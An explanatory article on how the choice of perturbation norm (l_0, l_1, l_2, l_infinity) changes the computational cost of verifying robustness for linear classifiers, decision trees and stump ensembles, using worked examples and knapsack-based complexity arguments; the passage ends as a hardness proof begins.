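# How the choice of perturbation norm changes the cost of verifying the robustness of simple classifiers

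## What does a robustness check ask, and what does each norm let an attacker do?

A robustness check, or robustness verification, determines whether small changes to an input can alter a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a list of numbers, called features, such as the pixels of a scanned digit, the word counts of an email, or the readings in a patient's record. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary test data give a different label after a change too small for a person to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and accuracy offers little protection against them. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) compared seven classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from handwritten 6s, and found that ensembles of decision trees were among the most accurate and were the easiest to fool.

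We usually measure how small a perturbation is with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number. The choice of norm affects how much computation the check needs. The standard case is an ensemble of decision stumps, a classifier that adds up the scores of many rules, each comparing one feature with one threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the exact check on such an ensemble is fast under l_0 and l_infinity, but NP-complete under every l_p in between.

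### The question, stated exactly

The check takes a classifier F, an input x, a norm and a radius ε. It asks whether

F(x + δ) = F(x) for every perturbation δ whose size is at most ε.

If even one δ breaks the equality, the answer is "not robust". The norm and the radius together define the threat model, which is the set of perturbations the attacker is assumed to be able to make.

Most classifiers compute a score before they output a label, which makes the robustness check a minimisation problem. With two labels, the check finds the lowest score within the radius and tests whether it is still on the right side of zero. For many labels, Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, subtract a rival label's score from the correct label's score, minimise the difference over the permitted inputs, and repeat for each rival. The input is robust if every minimum is positive.

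A closely related problem, and the one Kantchelian and colleagues work with, is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Once we know its size, we know the result of the check at every radius. We can also find that size by bisection, using repeated checks. If the input is robust at 0.5 but not at 1, we try 0.75 next. Ten checks shrink the interval about a thousandfold, so a fast method for either problem gives a fast method for the other, up to the chosen precision.

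An attack searches for one harmful δ. If it finds one, the input is not robust. If it fails, the input may be robust, or the search may have missed a harmful δ. Take a classifier with three features that gives the input (0, 0, 0) a score of 9 and changes its label when the score falls below 0. Raising the first feature to 0.5 lowers the score by 5, raising the second to 0.5 also lowers it by 5, and raising the third to 0.6 lowers it by 7. Smaller changes have no effect. Suppose the attacker may change the features by 1 in total. An attack that starts with the biggest drop raises the third feature, which brings the score to 2 and leaves 0.4, too little to lower the score with either of the other features. The attack fails, even though raising the first two features to 0.5 each would use exactly 1 and bring the score to −1.

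### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ_i for the change to feature i. For any finite p above 0, the l_p size of a perturbation is

(|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the l_p norm adds up the changes to the features, ignoring their signs, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and in the limit l_infinity is the size of the largest single change. l_0 is the number of features that changed. People call l_0 a norm by custom, but it isn't one, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm, whereas the number of changed features stays the same.

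The table compares the four norms on the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0). It also gives each norm's ball, the set of inputs within the radius, for a classifier with two features. The last column assumes that the attacker has already moved the first feature by 0.3 and that the radius is 0.5, or one feature for l_0.

| Norm | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0) | Ball in two dimensions | Largest change left for the second feature |
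|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | 2 | with a budget of one: two lines crossing at x, parallel to the axes | 0 |
| l_1 | 0.7 | diamond, its corners straight above, below and beside x | 0.2 |
| l_2 | 0.5 | circle | 0.4 |
| l_infinity | 0.4 | square, its sides parallel to the axes | 0.5 |

Each shape corresponds to a kind of tampering. The arms of the l_0 cross extend across each feature's full range, because l_0 limits only the number of features changed. It fits someone who can write anything in two fields of a loan application. The l_1 diamond limits the total change. It fits an employee who can shift the figures in an account by up to 1,000 dollars in total, whether in one entry or across twenty.

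Because the l_2 norm squares each change, one large change adds more to it than many tiny changes with the same total, so the norm suits diffuse noise. On a 28-by-28 image, moving a single pixel by 0.5 has the same l_2 size as moving all 784 pixels by about 0.018. The l_infinity norm models a tolerance on every reading. If each sensor in a plant is accurate to within half a degree, all of them may be off by half a degree at once, each in the most harmful direction.

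These distinctions matter less when features can only be 0 or 1. Every change to a feature then has size 1, so minimising the l_1 or l_2 distance is equivalent to minimising l_0, as Kantchelian and colleagues point out, and the l_infinity distance to any altered input is 1.

The same ε also allows very different perturbations under different norms. At equal radius, the l_1 diamond lies inside the l_2 circle, which lies inside the l_infinity square, so an input that is robust under l_infinity is also robust under l_2 and l_1 at that radius. The converse is false, and the difference between the norms is large in high dimensions. In the 784-pixel image, a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.1 has l_infinity size 0.1, l_2 size 2.8 and l_1 size 78.4.

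### Separate allowances and shared budgets

In the last column of the table, only l_infinity leaves the second feature its full 0.5. Under l_infinity every feature has its own allowance, and using one allowance takes nothing from the others. Under every other norm the features draw on one budget. For finite p above 0 the condition is

|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_n|^p ≤ ε^p,

so the budget is ε^p and a change of δ_i costs |δ_i|^p. That is why a move of 0.3 under l_2 leaves 0.4 rather than 0.2: it costs 0.09 out of 0.25, and the remaining 0.16 pays for a move of 0.4. Under l_0 each changed feature costs 1, whatever the size of the change.

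When the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, a check under l_infinity can solve n small, separate problems, one for each of the n features. It finds the worst value of each term within that feature's interval and adds up the results. If the norm instead limits the combined change across features, the attacker may not be able to reach all those worst values at once, so the check has to consider which features to change. Fifty features have more than 10^15 subsets, too many to check one by one. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap in earlier work to this difference. Research on verifying stumps and trees had concentrated on l_infinity, where the features are independent, and its methods did not carry over to norms that tie the features together.

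A shared budget does not by itself make a problem hard, though. Whether a verifier can avoid checking every subset of changes depends on how much of the budget each change uses, how much it helps the attacker, and whether it must be made in whole steps.

### The knapsack problem

The 0-1 knapsack problem is the standard model for allocating a limited budget to indivisible things. Given items that each have a weight and a value, the task is to choose whole items with the greatest total value while keeping their total weight within a capacity. Multiplying the changes and the budget in the three-feature example by ten turns it into a knapsack problem with weights 5, 5 and 6, values 5, 5 and 7, and capacity 10.

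Dynamic programming solves the knapsack problem by filling in a table. Each row adds one item to those available, and each column is a possible capacity. Each entry holds the best value achievable with that row's items and that column's capacity, which is the larger of two candidates. Leaving the new item out gives the value in the entry directly above, and including it gives the item's value plus the previous row's best value for the remaining capacity.

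| Items admitted | Capacity 0–4 | Capacity 5 | Capacity 6–9 | Capacity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| first and second | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| all three | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The answer is in the bottom right corner. At capacity 10, taking the third item gives 7, since the best value for the remaining capacity of 4 is 0. Leaving it out gives 10.

The problem is much easier if items can be split, like grain. It is then optimal to use a greedy method, which takes as much as fits of each item in decreasing order of value per unit of weight. In this example it takes all of the third item, worth 7 for a weight of 6, and four fifths of the first, for a total of 11. No other filling does better, because swapping any part of this for an equal weight left outside the knapsack would never raise the value. If items must stay whole, the same method takes the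 third item, has no room for another, and ends at 7, which is the same mistake as in the failed attack. If all the items weigh the same, the greedy method is optimal even without splitting, because the best choice is the most valuable items, up to the number that fit.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory measures an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of the input, meaning the number of digits needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that length. Sorting and the greedy method for divisible items both run in polynomial time, but trying every subset does not, because each extra item doubles the number of subsets.

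The knapsack table falls between these cases. For n items and capacity W, it has about n × W entries. A capacity of 10^10 takes only eleven digits to write, but its table has ten billion columns. Adding one digit to every weight and to the capacity makes the input slightly longer and the table ten times wider. Such an algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits. It is fast when the numbers are small or coarsely rounded.

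NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can these items reach a value of 10 within capacity 10?" is in NP, because anyone can check the certificate "first and second" by adding up the numbers. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. The 0-1 knapsack question is NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conjecture that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is strictly smaller than NP is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

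For the classifiers discussed here, deciding whether an attack exists is an NP problem. The perturbation is the certificate, which we can check by measuring it, running the classifier, and seeing whether the label changes. Deciding whether the input is robust is the complementary problem, so it belongs to coNP, the class in which every "no" has a short certificate. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) uses this reasoning to place robustness under l_1 and l_infinity in coNP for networks built from piecewise-linear units, with the violating input as the certificate for "no".

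Researchers often blur the distinction and call both questions NP-complete. For example, Wang and colleagues define the check as deciding whether the input is robust, then prove it NP-complete with a construction in which "yes" means that an attack exists. The distinction hardly matters for running time, since an exact algorithm for one question also answers the other once yes and no are swapped. But it affects how easily an answer can be checked. Anyone can quickly confirm a successful attack, while a proof of robustness has to cover every permitted perturbation and may be very long.

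### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that carries out the check. A sound verifier never calls a non-robust input robust. A complete one also certifies every robust input. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) notes that papers usually write "complete" for "sound and complete". An attack that reports "robust" whenever its search fails is not sound.

A verifier that gives up completeness can be faster. In the three-feature example, the verifier could allow partial changes, which the real attacker cannot make, so that four fifths of a change gives four fifths of the drop. The greedy method then puts the largest possible drop at 11, when the true figure is 10. If the starting score were 12, the verifier would correctly certify the input. At 10.5 the input is still robust, since the best real attack leaves a score of 0.5, but the verifier computes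 −0.5 and cannot certify it. Because its errors always overestimate the attacker, the verifier is sound but incomplete. Li and colleagues describe attacks as overestimating the true robustness and verifiers as underestimating it.

### Hard in the worst case

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every exact algorithm for an NP-complete problem is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may not turn up in practice. *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* (da Silva, de Queiroz and Schouery, 2026) reports that a knapsack solver from 1999 runs in nearly linear time on most instances, and that on most benchmarks its slowest step is often sorting the items. Researchers had to search for hard cases, and in 2022 one group published 3,240 of them, with at most 1,200 items each, designed to have huge numbers of almost equally good solutions. All 263 instances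 that remained unsolved after two hours had a capacity of 10^10, so the difficulty came with the size of the numbers, as expected for a problem with a pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

Robustness checks can also be fast in practice. Wang and colleagues ran the exact l_1 check on ensembles of 20 stumps with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact method that can take exponential time. The average time per input ranged from 0.017 to 0.11 seconds across five datasets. Twenty stumps is a small model, however, and a fast check on one model is little evidence that the check will be fast on another. Kantchelian and colleagues found the running times of their MILP method acceptable on ordinary tree ensembles, including one of 1,000 boosted trees. But when they trained another 1,000 trees, somewhat deeper, to resist l_0 attacks, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

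## Which classifiers are easy to check under every norm?

Linear classifiers and single decision trees allow an exact robustness check in polynomial time under l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_infinity. The norm changes the answer, and for linear classifiers it can also change the algorithm.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the total. With d features, the score is

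w·x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d + b.

Suppose the score is positive. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ, which doesn't depend on x, so the attacker wants w·δ to be as negative as the budget allows. Hölder's inequality limits how far it can go:

|w·δ| ≤ ||w||_q × ||δ||_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The quantity ||w||_q is the l_q size of the weights, and l_q is known as the dual norm of l_p. The dual of l_2 is l_2 itself, while l_1 and l_infinity are duals of each other. Since the attacker must keep ||δ||_p within ε, the score can't fall below

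w·x + b − ε||w||_q.

This bound is exact, because for every p from 1 to infinity some perturbation reaches it. Under l_infinity, the attacker moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the |w_i|. Under l_1, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest |w_i|, because a unit of change there lowers the score the most. Under l_2, the attacker moves the input directly against w. For other values of p between 1 and infinity, the size of the change to each feature is proportional to |w_i|^(q−1), which turns Hölder's inequality into an equality.

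The formula is therefore exact, and a verifier can evaluate it in one pass over the weights. Setting it to zero gives the critical radius, the score divided by ||w||_q. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves this along with the perturbation that attains it. For w = (3, 4) and an input with score 6, the results are:

| Norm | Dual norm of w | Critical radius | Perturbation that brings the score to 0 |
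|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | (−0.86, −0.86) |
| l_2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 6/5 = 1.2 | (−0.72, −0.96) |
| l_1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 6/4 = 1.5 | (0, −1.5) |

The last column shows how the attack changes with the norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows the same pattern on a large image classifier, where the smallest harmful perturbation spreads over all the pixels as p grows and is concentrated on a few as p approaches 1.

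Here the critical radius under l_infinity is 5/7 of the radius under l_2. This ratio depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Sorting a test set from least to most robust therefore gives the same order under every norm.

The norm affects which linear classifier is the most robust. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that when the training data are linearly separable, finding the linear classifier with the largest guaranteed radius amounts to minimising the dual norm of the weights. This dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values for l_infinity perturbations and the largest absolute value for l_1 perturbations.

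With more than two labels, the verifier repeats the calculation for each rival label, using the difference between the predicted label's weight vector and the rival's, and keeps the smallest radius. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive this radius as a special case of a bound for any differentiable classifier. The bound replaces the weights with the largest gradient near the input, so it may underestimate the radius. For a linear classifier, the bound is exact because the gradient is constant.

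### Why l_0 needs separate treatment

Hölder's inequality doesn't cover l_0, which limits how many features change but not by how much. If features can take any value, no input to a linear classifier is robust to a change in one feature, unless all the weights are zero. In the example, lowering the first feature by slightly more than 2 removes more than 6 from the score. A smaller nonzero weight would only require a larger change.

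One response is to change the classifier. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) replaces the sum of the products w_ix_i with a truncated sum that omits the k largest and k smallest products. An attacker who changes k features can't move this score arbitrarily far, because the sum excludes extreme products. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies the same kind of classifier. The truncated score isn't linear, so the formulas above don't apply to it.

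The other response is to restrict each feature to the values it can have. A pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1, and a word count can't be negative. The most an attacker can gain by changing one feature is then the absolute value of its weight times the distance from its current value to the end of its range in the harmful direction. These gains add up, and every changed feature counts equally under l_0, so the worst attack on k features changes the k features with the largest gains, and a verifier can find it by sorting the gains.

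Suppose that in our example the input is (1.8, 0.6), the constant b is −1.8, and neither feature can go below zero. The score is still 6. Lowering the first feature to zero reduces the score by 3 × 1.8 = 5.4, and lowering the second to zero reduces it by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Changing only one feature therefore can't flip the label, but changing both can.

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) considers a weaker attacker who can only delete features, as happens when a sensor fails. It warns against giving any one feature too much weight. For a linear score, deleting a feature removes the term w_ix_i, so the worst k deletions are again those with the k largest gains.

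### What valid ranges do to the other norms

The dual-norm formula assumes that the attacker can use the whole ball around x. If part of the ball lies outside the valid ranges, the formula includes some impossible perturbations, so it is still sound but no longer complete. With the ranges above and an l_2 radius of 1.3, the formula gives a worst score of 6 − 1.3 × 5 = −0.5, but the lowest score the attacker can reach is about 0.14.

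The check must apply the valid ranges while computing the perturbation, and the way to do this depends on the norm. Finding the best unrestricted perturbation and then clipping it to the ranges does not reliably find the lowest score. For l_2, clipping changes the perturbation from (−0.72, −0.96) to (−0.72, −0.6), which lowers the score only to 1.44, although a better use of the budget could lower it further.

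Under l_1 the check becomes the knapsack problem with divisible items. Each feature is an item whose size is the distance it can move and whose value per unit is the absolute value of its weight. Because the score is linear, half a move gives half the gain, so the greedy method is optimal. In the example, it lowers the second feature by its full 0.6 to gain 2.4, then lowers the first feature by 1.2 to gain the remaining 3.6. The critical radius rises from 1.5 to 1.8.

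For images, limiting each feature to its permitted range changes the attack considerably. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, use an l_1 radius of 12 for pixels that range from 0 to 1, so the attacker can't put the whole perturbation in one pixel. They calculate that for a random input, the best perturbation of a linear score changes, on average, more than twice as many features as the radius, or more than 24 here. Earlier l_1 attacks on image classifiers handled the ranges only approximately and missed some permitted inputs. The corrected attack showed that previous work had overestimated l_1 robustness.

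Under l_2 the verifier searches for a single number, λ. It moves each feature by λ|w_i| in the harmful direction, or to the end of its range if that comes first, and increases λ until the score reaches zero. In the example, the second feature reaches its limit at λ = 0.15, when the total gain is 3.75. The first feature keeps moving until λ = 0.4, when it has moved by 1.2. The perturbation is (−1.2, −0.6), with an l_2 size of 1.34. The gain grows linearly with λ until another feature reaches its limit, so the verifier can sort the features by the λ at which they stop and calculate the final λ directly. *FairRARI* (2026), a paper on fair web-page ranking, uses the general form of this result to find the nearest point on a plane inside a box.

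The l_infinity version replaces λ|w_i| with a common distance t. Every feature moves by t or by the distance available, whichever is smaller. Here the second feature stops at 0.6 and the first continues to 1.2, so the critical radius is 1.2. The perturbation is the same under all three norms because once one of the two features reaches its limit, the other must make up the rest of the required change.

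Hein and Andriushchenko prove that all three methods take on the order of d log d steps, roughly the time needed to sort the features. The methods can also detect when no valid input has the other label. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a simple test for this that adds up each feature's worst contribution over its full range. If the second feature in the example could fall by only 0.1, the total possible gain would be 5.8, and the input would be robust at any radius.

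Exponents p between 0 and 1, which define a measure of size but not a norm, are an exception. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that finding the nearest valid input on the boundary is a convex problem for p ≥ 1. In a convex problem, a solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best overall. This fails for p below 1, where limits on the range of input values can make even a linear classifier hard to check.

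To see why, let p = 1/2, so that changing feature i by δ_i uses √|δ_i| of the attacker's budget. Let a_1, …, a_d be positive whole numbers, give feature i the weight 1/a_i, and let the attacker lower it by at most a_i². A full move uses a_i of the budget and lowers the score by a_i. A quarter of that move uses half as much budget but lowers the score by only a quarter as much, so partial moves waste budget. With a budget of C, the attacker can lower the score by C only if some of the a_i add up to exactly C. Deciding whether they do is a 0-1 knapsack problem in which every item's weight equals its value, which is NP-complete. Without the limits on each feature's range, the problem is easy because the best attack puts the whole budget into the feature with the largest weight, as under l_1.

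### Single decision trees

A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step. The result determines the next comparison, and the last one leads to a leaf, which gives the label. A small change to the input doesn't affect the label unless a feature crosses a threshold, so there is no slope to measure with a dual norm.

The verifier can instead work with the leaves. Every question on the way to a leaf restricts one feature to one side of a threshold, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box, with an interval of allowed values for each feature. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) finds the boxes by working down from the root, whose box is the whole input space. At each question, the two branches' boxes differ from their parent's in only one interval.

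An attacker who wants to reach a particular leaf must move x into its box. If the box allows values of feature i from L_i to U_i, the nearest point z has the coordinates

z_i = min(max(x_i, L_i), U_i).

A feature that already lies in its interval stays where it is, and any other feature moves to the nearer end of its interval. The resulting point z is nearest under every l_p, including l_0, because any other point in the box changes each feature by at least as much, and no l_p size falls when a change gets larger. The sides of the box are parallel to the axes, so the attacker can move less along one feature without having to move further along another. A sloping linear boundary forces that trade-off, which is why the table for w = (3, 4) has a different perturbation in every row.

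For each leaf with a different label, the verifier finds z, measures z − x in the chosen norm, and compares the result with ε. With n leaves and d features, this takes on the order of dn steps. The smallest of these distances is the critical radius, so the verifier doesn't need bisection. Chen and colleagues developed the method for l_infinity, and Wang and colleagues extended it to every p from 0 to infinity. If the features have valid ranges, the verifier intersects each box with them. The result is still a box or is empty, so the ranges don't cause the difficulty they can cause for a linear classifier.

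A tree might first test whether feature 1 is at most 0.5 and, if so, return "accept". Otherwise it tests whether feature 2 is at most 0.7 and returns "accept" if it is and "reject" if it isn't. This tree labels the input (0.2, 0.3) "accept".

| Leaf | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Label | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 0.5 | any value | accept | (0, 0) |
| B | above 0.5 | up to 0.7 | accept | (0.3, 0) |
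| C | above 0.5 | above 0.7 | reject | (0.3, 0.4) |

Only leaf C matters, because moving to B leaves the label unchanged. Its distance from the input is 2 under l_0, 0.7 under l_1, 0.5 under l_2 and 0.4 under l_infinity. At a radius of 0.45, the input is robust under l_1 and l_2 but not under l_infinity. Under l_0, it is robust to a change in one feature but not in two.

A value of exactly 0.5 or 0.7 counts as "at most" the threshold, so it falls outside leaf C. The attacker therefore has to go slightly past both thresholds. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) adds a tiny amount to each such change, which matters only when the distance exactly equals the radius.

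The choice of leaf can also depend on the norm. Suppose a new split at leaf A sends inputs whose second feature is above 0.9 to a "reject" leaf. Reaching this leaf requires the change (0, 0.6), which has size 1 under l_0 and 0.6 under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity. The new leaf is nearer than C under l_0 and l_1, but C remains nearer under l_2 and l_infinity. Unlike for a linear classifier without ranges, no fixed factor converts one norm's radius into another's, so the verifier has to compare the leaves again for each norm.

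Calzavara and colleagues speed up the calculation further by computing the boxes once and reusing them for every input. For a single check, Chen and colleagues measure the distances during the walk down the tree, which removes the factor d and leaves about n steps. Each question changes only one interval, so the verifier can update the largest change so far, the count of changed features, or the sum of p-th powers without looking at the other features. Distances never shrink on the way down, so it can also skip every branch that is already out of reach.

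### Why neither check has to search through subsets

Attacking a linear classifier resembles the 0-1 knapsack problem in that changes to all features share one budget, but for p ≥ 1 the attacker gains nothing by making all-or-nothing changes. A closed formula gives the best use of the budget, or sorting does if the features are limited to valid ranges. In a tree, the changes are all-or-nothing, since a feature either crosses a threshold or doesn't. But each leaf specifies exactly which thresholds the attacker must cross, so the verifier only has to compare the perturbation sizes that the n leaves require.

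The check is fast relative to the size of the tree, but some decision rules need very large trees. The earlier three-feature example can be written as a tree that tests each feature once on each path. This tree has eight leaves, one for every combination of changes. Four of them have the other label, so the verifier compares four distances. With fifty such features, the same construction needs 2^50 leaves. A stump ensemble expresses the same rule with fifty stumps, so the number of regions may grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble for a verifier that lists them all.

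## Why are stump ensembles easy to check under l_0 and l_infinity but NP-complete under l_1 and l_2?

Each stump tests a single feature, so a verifier can work out separately how far a change to each feature could lower the ensemble's score, without listing all the ensemble's regions. It must then find the most harmful combination of changes within the attacker's budget. This takes little more than sorting and adding under l_0 and l_infinity, but is as hard as the 0-1 knapsack problem under l_1 and l_2.

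### One step function for each feature

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write a stump that compares feature c with threshold b as

w_l + w_r · 1[x_c ≥ b],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The stump returns w_l below the threshold and w_l + w_r from the threshold upwards, so w_r is the jump in the score when the feature rises past b. An ensemble adds up T stumps. If we group the stumps by the feature they test, the score becomes

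F(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_d(x_d).

Each g_j is a step function that stays constant between neighbouring thresholds. If T_j stumps test feature j, then g_j has at most T_j + 1 levels, so the d functions have at most T + d levels in total. Fifty stumps on fifty features give at most 100 levels, compared with 2^50 regions. A deeper tree tests several features in combination, so its score doesn't split in this way. Wang and colleagues use the same decomposition, although their printed formula for the levels swaps the left and right scores.

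Suppose that four stumps test a feature whose current value is 0.5, with thresholds at 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their combined contribution might look like this:

| Feature value | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Distance from 0.5 | just over 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Change in the score | −1 | 0 | −3 | +1 | −5 |

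Only two of these moves are useful to the attacker. Raising the feature to 0.6 lowers the score by 3, and raising it to 0.9 lowers it by 5. Moving below 0.4 achieves less than moving to 0.6 and requires a slightly longer move, and stopping at 0.7 raises the score.

Let D_j(r) be the largest drop that the attacker can get by moving feature j by at most r. In the example, it is 0 for r below 0.1, 3 from 0.1 up to 0.4, and 5 from 0.4 onwards. The lowest score the attacker can reach is F(x) minus the largest possible value of

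D_1(r_1) + D_2(r_2) + … + D_d(r_d),

and the norm determines which distances r_j the attacker may use together:

- Under l_infinity, every r_j may be as large as ε.
- Under l_0 with a budget of K features, K of the r_j are unlimited and the rest are zero.
- Under l_p for finite p above 0, the sum of the r_j^p may not exceed ε^p.

### l_infinity: add up the separate minima

Under l_infinity the features have separate allowances, so the lowest score is the sum of the lowest values that the functions g_j take within ε of the current input. Andriushchenko and Hein's verifier finds each of these values as follows:

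1. Collect the stumps that test feature j, and merge those with the same threshold.
2. Keep the thresholds between x_j − ε and x_j + ε, because the attacker can't cross any others.
3. Sort these thresholds.
4. Start at x_j − ε and move upwards, adding each stump's jump to a running total and storing the position of the lowest total.

The input is robust if the sum of the lowest values over all features is positive.

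In the example, a radius of 0.3 lets the feature take values from 0.2 to 0.8. From left to right across that interval, its contribution is 3, 4, 1 and then 5. The attacker reaches the minimum of 1 by raising the feature by 0.1, whereas raising it by the full 0.3 would increase the score. Moving further in the harmful direction always helps the attacker against a linear classifier, but with stumps the worst value may lie inside the interval, so trying only the two ends can miss it. Andriushchenko and Hein accept this risk in a separate heuristic attack on boosted trees, which tries only the corners of the l_infinity ball. They argue that a small ball is unlikely to contain a harmful region that includes none of its corners.

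The exact check takes on the order of T log T steps, because it may have to sort all T thresholds. The thresholds don't depend on the input, so a verifier that checks many inputs can sort them once, and each check then takes a single pass over the stumps. The same method handles more than two labels, because the difference between two labels' scores is an ensemble of 2T stumps if each label has T.

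The method also gives the critical radius. The lowest score can change only when ε reaches the distance to another threshold, so the score takes at most T + 1 values. Andriushchenko and Hein try these distances in increasing order until the label changes, which takes on the order of T² log T steps in the worst case. Because the lowest score never rises as ε grows, bisection over the sorted distances would need only about log T checks.

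### l_0: take the largest drops

An attacker with an l_0 budget of K can change K features to any values. For each feature, the verifier subtracts the lowest level of g_j from its current level to find the largest possible drop. In the example, this drop is 5, from raising the feature to 0.9. As with a linear classifier, the drops add up and each changed feature uses one unit of the budget, so the worst attack changes the K features with the largest drops.

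Wang and colleagues give the running time as O(T + d log d), which means that the number of steps grows no faster than T + d log d. The T term is for a pass over all the levels, and the d log d term is for sorting the d drops. They call the method linear in one place and "linearithmic", meaning n log n, in others. Linearithmic is the accurate word for the method as they describe it, because the sort adds a logarithmic factor. The pass over the levels is linear if the thresholds are already in order, as they assume.

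The verifier can avoid that sort because the order of the K largest drops doesn't matter. A selection algorithm finds the K-th largest of d numbers in time proportional to d, and one more pass picks out the K drops. If the thresholds are already sorted, the whole check takes on the order of T + d steps, which is linear. Sorting the drops is still useful for finding the critical budget, because adding them from the largest down shows how many features the attacker must change to flip the label.

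Wang and colleagues ran the l_0 check on ensembles of 20 stumps trained to resist l_infinity attacks. The checks averaged at most 0.012 seconds per input. The classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 5s could withstand arbitrary changes to 3.33 pixels on average, and the one for 2s and 6s could withstand changes to 1.22. On a diabetes dataset the average was 0, because every test input was either already misclassified or could be misclassified by changing one feature. The check is complete, so this result reflects a weakness of the classifier, not a failure of the verifier. The same diabetes ensemble had an error rate of only 35% under an l_1 budget of 0.05, which also limits the size of the changes.

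The l_0 argument does not require step functions. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study generalized additive models, whose score is a weighted sum of one-feature functions of any shape. The l_0 check is to decide whether changing at most a given number of features can alter the label. They show that this takes polynomial time when the functions are cubic splines, which are smooth curves made by joining cubic polynomials. It is NP-complete when the functions are small neural networks over continuous features, because finding the extreme values of a single function can already be hard. If each feature has only a fixed number of possible values, the check is easy for any functions, because the verifier can try every value of each feature. With stumps, the lowest level of each function is always easy to find, so any hardness must come from combining the features.

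### The three-feature example under each norm

The three-feature classifier is an ensemble of three stumps. Two return 3 if their feature is below 0.5 and −2 otherwise. The other returns 3 if its feature is below 0.6 and −4 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0) the score is 9, and crossing the thresholds lowers it by 5, 5 and 7. The table shows the most harmful attack just below the critical radius, or close to it, and at a radius where the label flips.

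| Norm and radius | Cost of each change | Budget | Most harmful changes within the budget | Lowest score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, 0.49 | not added together | 0.49 for each feature | none | 9 | holds |
| l_infinity, 0.5 | not added together | 0.5 for each feature | first and second | −1 | flips |
| l_0, K = 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | third | 2 | holds |
| l_0, K = 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | third and either of the others | −3 | flips |
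| l_1, 0.99 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.99 | third | 2 | holds |
| l_1, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.0 | first and second | −1 | flips |
| l_2, 0.70 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.36 | 0.49 | third | 2 | holds |
| l_2, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.36 | 0.5625 | first and second | −1 | flips |

At the l_1 radius of 1.0, choosing changes by their drop per unit of budget misses the attack, as it did in the knapsack version. This method picks the third feature first because it has a ratio of 7/0.6 ≈ 11.7, compared with 10 for each of the others.

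The same rule happens to succeed at the l_2 radius of 0.75. Squaring the distances makes the longer move relatively larger, so the third feature now gives 7/0.36 ≈ 19.4 per unit of squared distance, while the first and second each give 20. The rule picks those two and finds the attack. Changing the norm can therefore change how the features rank, and a rule that works under one norm may fail under another.

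With three features, trying all eight combinations is easy. But the theorem of Wang and colleagues implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the right combination for every stump ensemble when p is strictly between 0 and infinity.

### Turning a knapsack into a stump ensemble

The proof translates any 0-1 knapsack problem into a robustness check in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for checking robustness would also solve the knapsack problem in polynomial time.

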